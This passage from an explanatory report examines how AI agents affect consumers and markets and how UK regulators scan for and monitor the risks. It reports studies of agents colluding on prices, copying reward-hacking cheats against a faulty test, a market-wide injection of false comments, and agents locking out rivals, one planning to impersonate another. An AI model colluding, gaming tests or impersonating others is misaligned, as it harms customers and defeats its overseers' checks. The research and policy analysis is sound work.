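Even a steered agent can leave people better off on average. In the broadband example, it saves £168 for a customer who would not otherwise have switched and costs £96 for one who would have found the £27 deal alone. If all customers are of these two types, the average customer gains as long as fewer than about 64% would have found the better deal. This calculation leaves out the time the agent saves, which would increase the gain, and botched switches, which would reduce it. If one switch in 50 went wrong and cost the customer £200, the average gain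 would fall by only £4, but the harm could be much greater for a household whose emergency alarm runs over its broadband.

The calculation also assumes that prices stay the same. If customers stop comparing deals and providers compete by paying higher commissions, even the best offer may rise above £27, partly because of the agent. The people with the most to gain may also get the worst service. The DRCF notes that speech recognition works poorly on atypical speech and that language models perform worse in less widely used languages.

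A few design choices would make the benefits much more likely to outweigh the risks. The agent could show the cheapest suitable offer next to the one it recommends, along with any commission, and ask before it signs a contract or cancels a service. Its supplier could agree to pay for wrong switches, which would give the supplier a reason to prevent them. A regulator could check for steering by sending an agent the same request many times and changing only which provider pays commission. The CMA already uses its own agent to look for drip pricing, so it seems able to run a test like this.

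## Which risks appear only when many agents interact?

Repeating a request can expose steering by one shopping agent, but not the effects of many agents reacting to each other, because a test of one agent holds everything around it fixed.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked a group of agents to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote small programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking often is a reasonable tactic for an agent that has the system to itself, so a test of one agent would probably have found nothing wrong.

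A multi-agent system is any set of agents that exchange information or tasks, even if different organisations run them. Pricing agents at rival shops count, because they read each other's prices. Researchers have studied three risks in such systems: pricing agents may settle on high prices, many agents may make the same mistake at once, and bad behaviour may spread from one agent to the next.

### High prices without an agreement

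*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. They set their prices simultaneously, see the results and repeat this for 200 periods, which economists call a repeated Bertrand game. If each seller charges its most profitable price given the others' prices, all four charge 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per period. A single company that owned all four would charge 2.05, and each seller would earn 0.20. But when the others charge 2.05, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08.

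If the sellers met only once, the temptation to cut would destroy the high price. Now suppose that they all charge 2.05 until somebody cuts, and 1.33 forever afterwards. The cut gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later period, so by the second period after the cut it has cost more than it earned. If a seller values the next period's profit at δ times this period's, the cut doesn't pay as long as

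δ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54

In algorithmic collusion, pricing software leads sellers to charge what a cartel would, although nobody has agreed to anything. This can happen with or without instructions to the software to collude. Each seller keeps its price high because the others would punish a price cut. The sellers must be able to see a price cut, but they never have to carry out the punishment if the threat is enough.

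In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would collude on their own. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 periods. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation. The researchers tried two wordings of the instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. With the first, total profits came close to a monopolist's. The second added a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and prices were lower than with the first.

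Fish and colleagues then rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent set substantially higher prices, so written concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Later experiments used different AI models as sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1, while Lee used the cheapest models from four companies. The percentages for Lee's markets are calculated from the average prices.

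| Study | Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | Two similar agents with long-term goals | 22% |
| | Same, but one cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| | Same, but one sees less of the market's price data | 7% |
| | Three similar agents | 36% |
| | Five similar agents | 3% |
| Lee | Four Claude agents | 44% |
| | Two Claude and two Gemini agents | 56% |
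| | Four DeepSeek agents | 13% |
| | Four GPT agents | 97% |
| | One agent from each company | 6% |

The GPT agents charged the most, but didn't earn the higher profits a cartel seeks. Their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers left, and on average the agents earned less than they would have by competing. The high prices still harm customers, and a regulator that looked only for unusually high profits would miss that harm.

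More sellers make collusion harder to sustain, as economists would expect, but three sellers sustained it better than two, possibly because sellers gain more from colluding when there are more of them. In the kind of market Lee studied, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four.

There is only weak evidence that using different models prevents collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that a large and a small version of a model colluded almost as well as two large ones. Lee's mixed markets, taken together, were not significantly less collusive than those where all agents used the same model. The market with one agent from each company looks much more competitive, but no effect of mixing, including this one, remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. There is much stronger evidence that the models themselves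 differ, with Claude and Gemini clearly more collusive than DeepSeek and GPT.

How a company sets up its agent can also affect prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets for identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Older learning algorithms mostly push prices in these markets down towards cost. Agents that saw the full price history and posted a new price every period kept prices high. When agents instead received a summary every 25 periods and answered with a set of prices and a probability for each, prices drifted towards the competitive level. Auditors who examined only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

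Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had five sellers and five buyers trade metal in an auction where the competitive price was $90. The average trade price was $90.52 when sellers could message each other and $87.71 when they couldn't, a difference small enough to be noise. A message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents with thin margins had a clearer effect, raising the price to $96.26. A warning alone that a regulator was reading the messages lowered the price to $86.24, but when the sellers received both messages, it was $96.16.

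Some experiments find no collusion. The consultancy Keystone ran eight markets with GPT-4o and eight with o3-mini, and prices settled at the competitive level. But a company whose agent does collude may have little reason to replace it with a competitive one. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time (2026)* compares six pricing strategies and finds two that earn close to full collusive profits, and a firm using either gains nothing by switching to another of the six.

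### Evidence from real markets

All the prices above are simulated. Keppo and colleagues point out that language models haven't been setting prices long enough to produce much public data. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but nobody has shown that these tools collude.

The closest field evidence concerns older software. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. You would expect this if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. But the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted the software, which makes the finding less direct. Musolff found patterns consistent with tacit collusion among sellers on Amazon.

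The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) lists only these two studies as real-world support for the concern and reports no overall consensus among researchers. The CMA is also screening markets for algorithmic collusion, which is difficult because prices may rise together only because of a cost that all sellers share. Investigators need data on costs as well as prices to tell the difference.

The CMA suggests that businesses consider putting explicit anti-collusion rules in their agents' prompts. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such rules. But *Institutional AI (2026)* tested such a ban in another simulated market, and by Lee's account, only enforcement from outside the agents reduced collusion. Such a rule is probably worth including, but a company shouldn't assume it works without checking the prices.

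### The same mistake on the same day

Agents can also do damage together without responding to each other. In a hypothetical market, 100 investment funds each use a trading agent that misreads the news and sells everything on one trading day in 100. A test of any one agent would find a 1% failure rate, and on average one fund would sell by mistake each trading day.

If the agents make mistakes independently, ten or more funds will sell on the same day about once in 50,000 years. If all the agents use one model and misread the same news, they will all sell on one trading day in 100, or two or three times a year. Even if they shared only half of their mistakes, a mass sale would occur slightly more than once a year. The average failure rate is the same in all three cases, so better tests of individual agents wouldn't distinguish them.

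Agents built on the same model can behave very similarly. When Anthropic asked 30 of them to build a game, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents with different instructions and histories would presumably vary more.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much variety helps. They take the part of each agent's trading that isn't a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If σ² is the variance of this part for one agent, N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between them, then

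variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. For seven models in 64 trading scenarios, the variance was 0.021 for one model and could not fall below 0.010 however many were combined, so combining different models could remove only about half of it. More capable models were more correlated with each other, and coming from the same company made no clear difference to how correlated two models were. Buying from several suppliers may therefore protect a market less than hoped. However, seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs, so the link between capability and correlation is less certain than its statistical significance suggests.

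Agents that act alike don't always cause harm. When Ross and colleagues gave agents in a simulated market accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. This was an extreme test because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, which makes it more like a prompt injection aimed at a whole market than an ordinary rumour.

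In a bank run, by contrast, each agent responds to the others. A depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw has good reason to withdraw too. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents (2026)* tests seven models in bank runs and similar situations. It finds that stability depends on enough agents committing their money early, and that having capable agents does not guarantee stability.

Speaking in June as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) warned in *Agents of change* that agents reacting alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. Breeden also said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so the concern is about where markets are heading. Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty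 AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank has not adopted such a plan.

The idea suits shared mistakes, since stopping one fund in the example would leave 99 still selling. Exchanges already pause trading after steep falls, which gives people time to check whether the news is true. But a pause also prevents investors from selling when they need cash, and the agents may sell again when trading resumes if nobody has corrected the false report. Somebody would also have to decide quickly whether prices were falling because of faulty models or for a good reason.

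The Bank of England is looking for evidence on how likely such selling is. In April, The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding. In June, the Bank joined BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which puts AI portfolio managers in a simulated market.

### Cheating that spreads

In a cascading error, agents pass on a false statement, but they can also pass on a way of behaving. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

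Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could see what its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These teams produced their own cheats, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how easy their problems were to cheat on. Vaid also planted cheats in the record, which gives a cleaner comparison. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The rate was as high as 44% without a bad example because these agents had been told, in one sentence, that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests.

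Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from influencing other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. They had probably learned from the record how to pass a test that honest code always failed. The timing of warnings from honest agents also mattered a great deal. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had accepted it.

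Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but warnings kept it at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

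These are large effects, but most of the agents ran on a single model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Nobody has shown how often a first cheat appears in a company's own team of agents, or whether it would spread in other kinds of work. For instance, customer service agents might learn from a shared record that the system accepts a complaint as resolved even when nobody has paid the refund.

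### Who is responsible?

It is hard to blame any one fund for the mass sale, because none clearly did anything wrong. Each fund's agent acted on a report that looked credible, and a careful manager might also sell on bad news. Asking what would have happened without a particular fund doesn't identify one to blame either, because the market would have fallen almost as far if any one of the 100 had kept its shares.

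Collusion raises a similar problem. Lee found that, of the three collusive models, the one whose agents kept prices high earned the least, because the others charged a little less and took its customers. Fining the seller that led prices up would therefore punish the one that gained least. The seller that profited most looked the most competitive, so fining it would mean punishing a firm for charging less than its rivals.

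UK competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between businesses, but pricing by two agents that only watch each other's prices may involve neither. In a market investigation, the CMA may still be able to remedy the harm without first establishing that the firms reached an understanding. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, targets shared pricing tools. According to the legal blog SCOCAblog, the law leaves out conduct that looks like lawful, independent decisions.

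Responsibility for a cheat that spreads between agents is easier to assign when one company runs the whole team, because that company chose the agents, the tests and the shared record. It is much harder when one company owns the agent that cheated first, another owns the agent that copied it, and a third owns the record. Breeden doubts that a human can realistically oversee every action and thinks finance may need more sophisticated rules on accountability.

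### Would identities and shared logs help?

One proposed remedy, giving every agent an identity that others can verify, would help when a single agent is at fault. Anthropic had three agents rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. They began shutting down each other's work and locking each other out. One agent, running Opus 4.6, planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's software would leave it alone. The system therefore has to check a credential that the agent can't change or lend, rather than rely on the agent's own claim about who it is.

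Identifying agents does much less against collusion, because every price already comes with a seller's name. It might even help the sellers collude, since they must know who cut a price to punish that seller. In the mass sale, a label naming only each agent's owner would show 100 separate funds but not the model they shared. The label would have to include the model, its version and the main sources of information, which would also help a regulator measure how concentrated the suppliers are.

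The other proposal is a shared log of what agents do, which investigators could use to find out who cheated first and which check accepted the result. But if the agents can read the log, it may cause the problem it is supposed to expose. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through such a record. In the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, giving one seller less market data cut the price increase from 22% to 7%, so a log that showed everyone's prices could make collusion easier. It seems safer to let investigators read the full log and give agents only what they need for their work. Vaid also suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, though the experiments didn't include this.

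With a sufficiently detailed log, investigators could restart a pricing agent from a recorded moment, change what it had seen or written, and check whether it would have charged less, much as Fish and colleagues did. They can never do this with a human manager. They would need the same version of the model, and many runs because its answers vary. If the agent had kept its price high to avoid a price war, a court would still have to decide whether that was unlawful, since a human manager may reason the same way without breaking the law.

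## How do regulators look for risks before harm occurs?

Regulators try to spot risks early through horizon scanning, a structured search for developments that may cause harm later. An agent's log helps investigators once something has gone wrong, but horizon scanning has to rely largely on expectations, such as what firms plan to build and what specialists think could go wrong, and on any findings from small trials.

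For example, the DRCF describes how it produced its March 2026 paper on agents. A horizon-scanning team did desk research, developed scenarios and held workshops with specialists from all four regulators. It then combined the results with outside views. The process took just under six months, from a public call for views to the finished paper.

### Asking the people who build agents

The DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) ran from 10 October to 6 November. It invited developers, companies that use agents, lawyers, academics and civil society groups to answer any of six questions. Most were about regulation: what firms found difficult, where they wanted clarity, what helped or hindered innovation, and what informal advice they would like. Only the last was about the risks and opportunities people foresaw.

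The answers were mostly about regulation too. Respondents wanted to know how existing rules apply when an agent acts for a consumer. Companies said they couldn't realistically monitor every step when several agents make a decision together, and suggested that oversight focus on outcomes. Respondents also raised some specific risks, warning that a flaw in one agent could spread through connected systems and that firms already holding a lot of personal data might dominate the market for personal agents. Several supported "Know Your Agent" checks, which would verify who an agent belongs to, what it is trying to do and what it is allowed to do.

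The DRCF doesn't say how many responses it received, and it attributes views to "some" or "several" respondents, so readers can't tell whether a concern was common or shared by only two companies.

Firms also had reasons to be careful about what they wrote. The DRCF is not a separate legal entity, so according to the call, anything sent to it counted as sent to each of the four regulators, and people might be able to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. A retailer that reported its agent for sending refunds to the wrong customers would have been telling its data protection and consumer regulators at once, and a journalist might have obtained the report. The Act has exemptions for confidential and commercially sensitive material, but a firm's lawyers may not want to rely on them.

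A trade body can give firms some anonymity when they raise problems with regulators. UK Finance (2025) replied on behalf of the financial sector, combining feedback from members in retail banking, payments and financial technology, so no bank had to put its name to a problem. However, a summary of many firms' views is unlikely to include the details of one firm's near miss.

Because everyone was a volunteer, the replies may make a fault look rarer than it is. In an invented example, 100 firms build agents and 20 of them have found a serious fault. If 30% of the other firms reply but only 10% of those with the fault do, regulators can expect 26 replies, two of them from firms with the fault. Even if both firms disclose it fully, the fault will seem to affect about 8% of firms instead of 20%.

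But regulators don't need an accurate percentage for horizon scanning, because one honest reply is enough to put a risk on the list. If half of the affected firms that reply mention the fault, each of the 20 has a 5% chance of revealing it, and the chance that at least one does is 64%. For a fault that only two firms have found, the chance is about 10%. A call for views is therefore a reasonable way to discover common problems but a bad way to rank them, and it is nearly useless for finding rare ones.

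### From a scenario to a question

The DRCF took its scenarios from the ICO's January 2026 report on agents. The scenarios differ in how capable agents become and how widely people adopt them.

| | Low adoption | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Scarce simple agents | Just good enough to be everywhere |
| High capability | Agents in waiting | Ubiquitous agents |

In a workshop, specialists from the four regulators examined these futures for places where their powers overlap usefully and places where their remits seem to conflict. Moving data between agents is a plausible example of a conflict. Respondents regarded it as crucial for competition, since a customer whose agent has stored ten years of preferences won't readily switch to one that has none. But data minimisation requires limiting the data an agent holds to what it needs. The two aims can probably be reconciled, because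 data protection law also gives people a right to take their data with them, and the new agent could keep only the necessary part.

The DRCF's annex lists the scenarios but not the questions each one led to. The paper's discussion of responsibility comes closest to showing how a scenario led to a question, and it fits the "ubiquitous agents" scenario.

In that future, agents can find other services and connect to them without anyone setting up the link, and agents are so common that the service at the other end is often one too. Data from several organisations gets mixed with no human watching. It may be hard to find a controller, since no single organisation decided why and how to use the data. The customer doesn't know where to complain. The question for regulators is who should be responsible for the chain of agents.

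Changing one condition at a time shows what the question depends on. If agents were common but not very capable, they would mostly use a fixed list of partners, and a retailer could settle responsibility in its contracts beforehand. The more urgent problem would be compensation for large numbers of simple mistakes. If agents were capable but rare, the question about chains would remain, but regulators could deal with the few cases individually. Scenarios are useful here because they can show a regulator that a rule it needs in one future would be a waste of effort in another.

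Two axes leave a lot out, though. The DRCF lists nine variables that could shape how people use agents, including the prevailing commercial models and how closely agents are built into existing platforms. Some simplification is unavoidable, since nine variables with only two settings each would give 512 scenarios, but the choice of axes influences which harms come up. For example, the broadband agent steered its customer towards a more expensive contract because a provider paid commission. None of the four scenarios varies who pays for the agent, so a workshop could go through all of them without asking who pays, although the DRCF did raise undisclosed partnerships elsewhere in the paper.

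### Would probabilities help?

The DRCF calls the four futures plausible but attaches no probabilities to them, which makes it hard to use them to decide what to do first. Suppose joint guidance on chains of agents would cost the regulators £2 million in staff time, and would prevent £10 million of harm if "ubiquitous agents" arrives within three years but achieve nothing otherwise. The guidance is then worth producing only if that scenario has more than a 20% chance, and regulators can't tell from the scenarios whether it does.

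Scenarios reasonably leave out probabilities, because any probability for something as vague as "high adoption" would be a guess that looks like a measurement. They are meant to help find measures that work in several futures. For instance, in all four scenarios a retailer should keep records of what its agent did.

That still leaves the measures that pay off in only one future, and the vagueness is fixable. "High adoption" could become "at least 5 million UK adults let an agent make payments for them by the end of 2028". Specialists could give a probability for that, and the regulators could later check how well they had done. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

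(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 10% to an event that then happened would score 0.81, and someone who gave 70% would score 0.09, with lower scores being better. One forecast proves very little, but after 50 of them a regulator would have some idea of whether its specialists tend to expect change too early or too late. At the moment it can't find out. The DRCF writes about the "medium-term future" without giving a date, so no scenario can ever be late.

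### What happened to the findings

The DRCF had planned to release more detail on the responses in January 2026, according to *UK DRCF highlights risk based approach to agentic AI*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The foresight paper followed on 31 March.

In April the DRCF (2026) also published eight takeaways from its engagement with firms through a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables. Firms said that agents act faster than companies can review what they do, and suggested releasing new abilities in steps and monitoring each one. They wanted duties to depend on a system's autonomy and use, rather than a single rulebook for everything called an agent. Another idea was that an agent's authority should expire when its task is done. An agent asked to find a mortgage, for example, would lose its permissions once the mortgage is secured.

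That idea addresses a risk that is easy to miss, because an old permission causes no trouble until the agent or an attacker uses it. Talking to firms was therefore useful. However, the three participants quoted alongside the takeaways were from Salesforce, the travel site Skyscanner and a start-up called compostable.ai. Companies that build or plan to use agents know the most about them but also have the most to lose from strict rules.

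Neither the paper nor the takeaways changed any law. The ICO has the clearest way to turn foresight into rules, because it is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions and has invited organisations to send evidence about agents for it.

For 2026/27 the DRCF has planned three more pieces of horizon scanning:

- how people and firms will interact with digital services, and how those interfaces may become part of operating systems
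- consumer robots and other physical AI, which often depend on agents
- what everyday life might be like for consumers once several of the new technologies are in use together

It is also studying what consumers think about generative AI and agents. The DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* mentions this study and Ofcom research, due later in 2026, on how AI affects telecoms customers. The consumer study could partly make up for the limited reach of the call for views, since researchers can approach people who would never have written to a regulator.

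### The Mills Review

The FCA's board commissioned a more ambitious exercise for a single sector, asking Sheldon Mills, who was then close to leaving the regulator, how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) draws on 140 written submissions, meetings and roundtables in the UK and abroad, a consumer survey and focus groups.

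The survey found that one in five UK adults, about 11 million people, are already open to AI making decisions for them. Demand was strongest for complicated or high-stakes choices such as debt advice, pensions and investments. About 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few people realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply. The first figure measures willingness, so it doesn't predict how many people will let AI decide for them. Some of the 11 million will never do so, and others who said no may start when their banking app includes an agent.

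Mills expects four large changes: firms will put AI into almost every function, consumers will delegate more of their finances to agents, whoever controls those agents may gain market power, and both fraud and the defences against it will speed up. The review describes AI's growing role on a five-point scale: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues use the same labels, but in the review the consultant is the AI, which recommends while the human decides.

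The review finds the existing rules broadly sound. Firms asked for clarity about how to apply them, and none argued for changing the regime that makes named senior managers accountable. This is weak evidence that the regime will keep working, because firms rarely ask for stricter accountability. Mills also writes that accountability becomes harder to trace as autonomy grows.

The most important warning is that firms across the financial system that depend on similar models and suppliers could all fail together, as identical trading agents could. Mills adds that if enough consumers had agents looking for the best deal, money could move continuously, which might change pricing and products in markets such as savings. According to the review, low-interest accounts hold £300 billion. Assuming that people open to letting AI make decisions hold a fifth of that, £60 billion would leave those accounts,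 perhaps within days, if their agents all moved it. The savers would earn more, but a bank that relied on cheap deposits might have to replace them quickly.

A regulator that examines firms one at a time could miss this, because each agent would be doing its job properly. Mills therefore recommends an "agentic supervisory model", in which the FCA would use AI to look for patterns across firms, and stronger coordination across the system. The other recommendations are to:

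- secure and adapt the boundary of what the FCA regulates
- monitor the move to autonomous systems and adjust the rules
- expand the FCA's AI Lab
- prepare the foundations for agents in finance
- create a trusted public-interest AI service to help people with financial decisions

The FCA's board and executives decide which of these to take up.

The ICO's report and the Mills Review have different gaps. The ICO considered one area of law across the whole economy, and its list of risks includes little about competition or fraud. The Mills Review covered many kinds of harm, but only in retail finance. The DRCF's paper is broader than either, but it doesn't independently confirm the ICO's view of the risks because it started from the ICO's scenarios.

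Looking ahead to 2030 was also harder than expected. Mills writes that more than 20 frontier models appeared after the work began in late 2025, and that this pace was the review's main surprise. Mills thinks full autonomy is unlikely to suit either the current rules or the British public. That view depends partly on what people will accept, which could change faster than the rules.

### What regulators learn from sandboxes

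Interviews and workshops show what people expect an agent to do, but a regulator can observe what it actually does in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms test a product. The FCA opened one for financial technology in 2016 and now has two schemes for AI.

The Supercharged Sandbox, which the FCA set up with the chip company Nvidia, is for firms still experimenting. AI Live Testing, whose first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, is for firms about to deploy a system. The FCA planned a second group for each scheme during 2026 and has promised an evaluation of live testing by the end of March 2027.

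The FCA can learn different things from the two schemes. An early experiment can show what firms want to build and which rules confuse them, while a live test can show how customers behave. If a bank ran a live test of an agent that moves spare cash into savings, the FCA could learn things that a workshop would not reveal, such as how many customers understood what they had authorised, how often staff had to reverse a transfer, and whether the bank noticed the agent's mistakes before the customers did.

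The FCA's original sandbox scheme accepted 50 of the 146 applications it received in its first two rounds. Applicants had to show, among other things, that their idea was a genuine innovation and would benefit consumers. These conditions are sensible for a scheme that supports innovation, but they also exclude much of what a regulator would want to know about. For example, a company whose agent secretly favours the providers that pay it commission is unlikely to apply.

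Firms also gain from taking part. A 2020 study by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms which entered the FCA's original sandbox went on to raise about 15% more capital than comparable firms. A start-up hoping to impress investors will bring its best product and have its best staff monitor it. It may not mention that an earlier version emptied a test account, or that it expects to replace the underlying model a month after the trial. The FCA could ask about both. It could also require firms to keep reporting for some months after the trial, when the extra staff have returned to their normal work.

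Even an honest trial can be too small to reveal a rare harm. If an agent seriously harms one customer in 2,000, a trial with 1,000 people has a 61% chance of showing no such harm. If 11 million people then used agents with the same fault rate, about 5,500 of them would be seriously harmed. Simulated customers can help because a firm can run a million of them overnight, but they show only the unusual behavior that somebody thought to simulate.

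The FCA could run several participants' agents in the same simulated market to look for collusion or herding, which separate trials miss. The firms would first have to agree to let their agents interact with competitors' agents.

### Singapore publishes first and revises later

Other governments have also published documents on agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, two months before the British DRCF's paper. China issued a policy on intelligent agents in May 2026.

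IMDA built on a general AI framework from 2020 and used feedback from government agencies and companies. Under the resulting guidance, which is voluntary, organisations should assess and limit the risks before deployment, make particular people accountable, put technical controls in place, and give users the information they need to act responsibly.

IMDA calls the framework a living document and has asked organisations for comments and for case studies of agents they have deployed responsibly. The DRCF's paper records what four regulators thought in early 2026, and they expect to learn more by studying new topics. Singapore's method lets firms object to specific advice after trying it, which is easier than answering a broad question about future risks. It also relies on volunteers, which may be a worse problem here because a request for examples of responsible deployment will mostly bring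 in successes.

Singapore also runs a Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies that use AI with specialist testers. Outside testers have less reason than the developer to overlook a fault, though those who hope for repeat business may not be completely independent.

### "Early and openly"

By autumn 2026 large technology companies were preparing to launch personal agents in the UK. On 30 October the DRCF published its joint statement, which describes the four regulators' work on these products, how they will keep cooperating, and how existing law applies.

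Just over two weeks later, on 16 November, the regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) says the letter updated ministers on the regulators' joint work and set out what they expect from firms that bring personal agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's main complaint, that although some firms had come forward early and been constructive, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

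The regulators had been asking for views on agents for more than a year, and had offered an e-mail address, a webinar and roundtables. Some of the companies about to offer agents to the British public still hadn't talked properly to all of the regulators. This is the best available evidence that relying on voluntary participation has caused a problem in practice.

A company under pressure to launch will be tempted to put off talking to regulators. If it shows its plans to four regulators, it may have to answer objections from each of them, while a rival that doesn't consult them launches first. Talking early can also help, since a company that changes its terms before launch, as Meta did with Muse, may avoid a public dispute afterwards, but this benefit is less certain than the delay.

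A duty to notify regulators before launch would remove much of the advantage of keeping quiet, because rivals would have the same duty. To limit the paperwork for regulators, the duty could apply only to agents that can spend money or sign contracts for more than, say, 100,000 people. But a company could then grow slowly to the threshold and be well established before anyone looked at its agent.

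### Risks that belong to nobody

The DRCF limited its paper to risks that its members have a mandate to address, and left out wider social and environmental concerns. This keeps the findings practical, since a regulator can do little about a problem outside its powers. But new risks may well appear outside those mandates, in areas the paper doesn't cover.

The four regulators mainly consider people as consumers, but Tom Loosemore, who helped to set up the UK's Government Digital Service, points out that people will also use agents to deal with public services. Suppose an agent fills in a disability benefit claim and invents a detail about the claimant's health. The ICO could examine how the agent used personal data, and the CMA could look at what its supplier had promised. Neither regulator decides whether the benefits office should treat the false detail as fraud or as an honest mistake.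 Loosemore knew of no senior person in government who had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf.

Financial regulation has a similar gap. The FCA regulates particular activities, such as giving financial advice or arranging investments. Mills warns that general-purpose AI tools could influence people's financial decisions without clear oversight, depending on whether what they do counts as a regulated activity.

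The FCA addressed part of this on 24 November, four months after the review and on the day Muse launched in the UK. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Authorisation would also let the FCA find out more, because it can legally demand information from the firms it authorises instead of waiting for them to answer a call for views.

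## What do regulators measure once agents are in use?

Regulators can identify a risk through a call for views, but once agents are in use, someone has to check whether the risk is growing. Regulators try to do this with indicators, which are quantities they collect repeatedly, and financial supervisors have made the most progress.

The most detailed framework is in the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its reports are not binding. The report separates direct indicators, which measure what a supervisor cares about, from proxy indicators, which measure something that tends to accompany it. The share of banks that use AI in lending is a direct indicator of adoption, and the number of AI patents that banks file is a proxy.

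Patent applications can be a misleading proxy for AI adoption, because a bank that rents its model from a supplier has nothing to patent. Among the largest US banks, AI's share of all patent applications grew for most of a decade and then levelled off over the last three years, although adoption was probably rising fast in those years as language models spread through offices.

### Mostly voluntary, and at best once a year

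In early 2025 the FSB asked its members how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collect data on adoption, usually by surveying firms, and most of these exercises are voluntary. Fewer than half of the authorities collect data every year, and none do so more often.

Regulators don't agree on what to count as AI. Some use the definition in EU law or the similar one from the OECD, some have their own, and a few have none. Firms also classify models differently. If two banks each buy a model and modify it, one will report it as "third-party" and the other as "internally developed".

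Authorities find it even harder to judge how critical a system is. A supervisor may know that a bank uses a supplier's model in 40 places, but not which of them would delay customers' payments if the model stopped working. The few authorities that ask about this mostly rely on the bank's own assessment.

The table condenses the FSB's suggestions, with an obstacle to each.

| Vulnerability | What an authority could count | What gets in the way |
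|---|---|---|
| Dependence on suppliers | AI applications that come from third parties; critical services that rest on one supplier; cost and performance of the alternatives | Few authorities know which services are critical |
| Markets moving together | Firms using each common model or data source; statistical links between AI use and price swings; how autonomous the models in key markets are | All of these are proxies, and causes are hard to establish |
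| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks on financial firms; staff leaking data to outside AI tools; incidents at suppliers | General incident data often doesn't single out AI |
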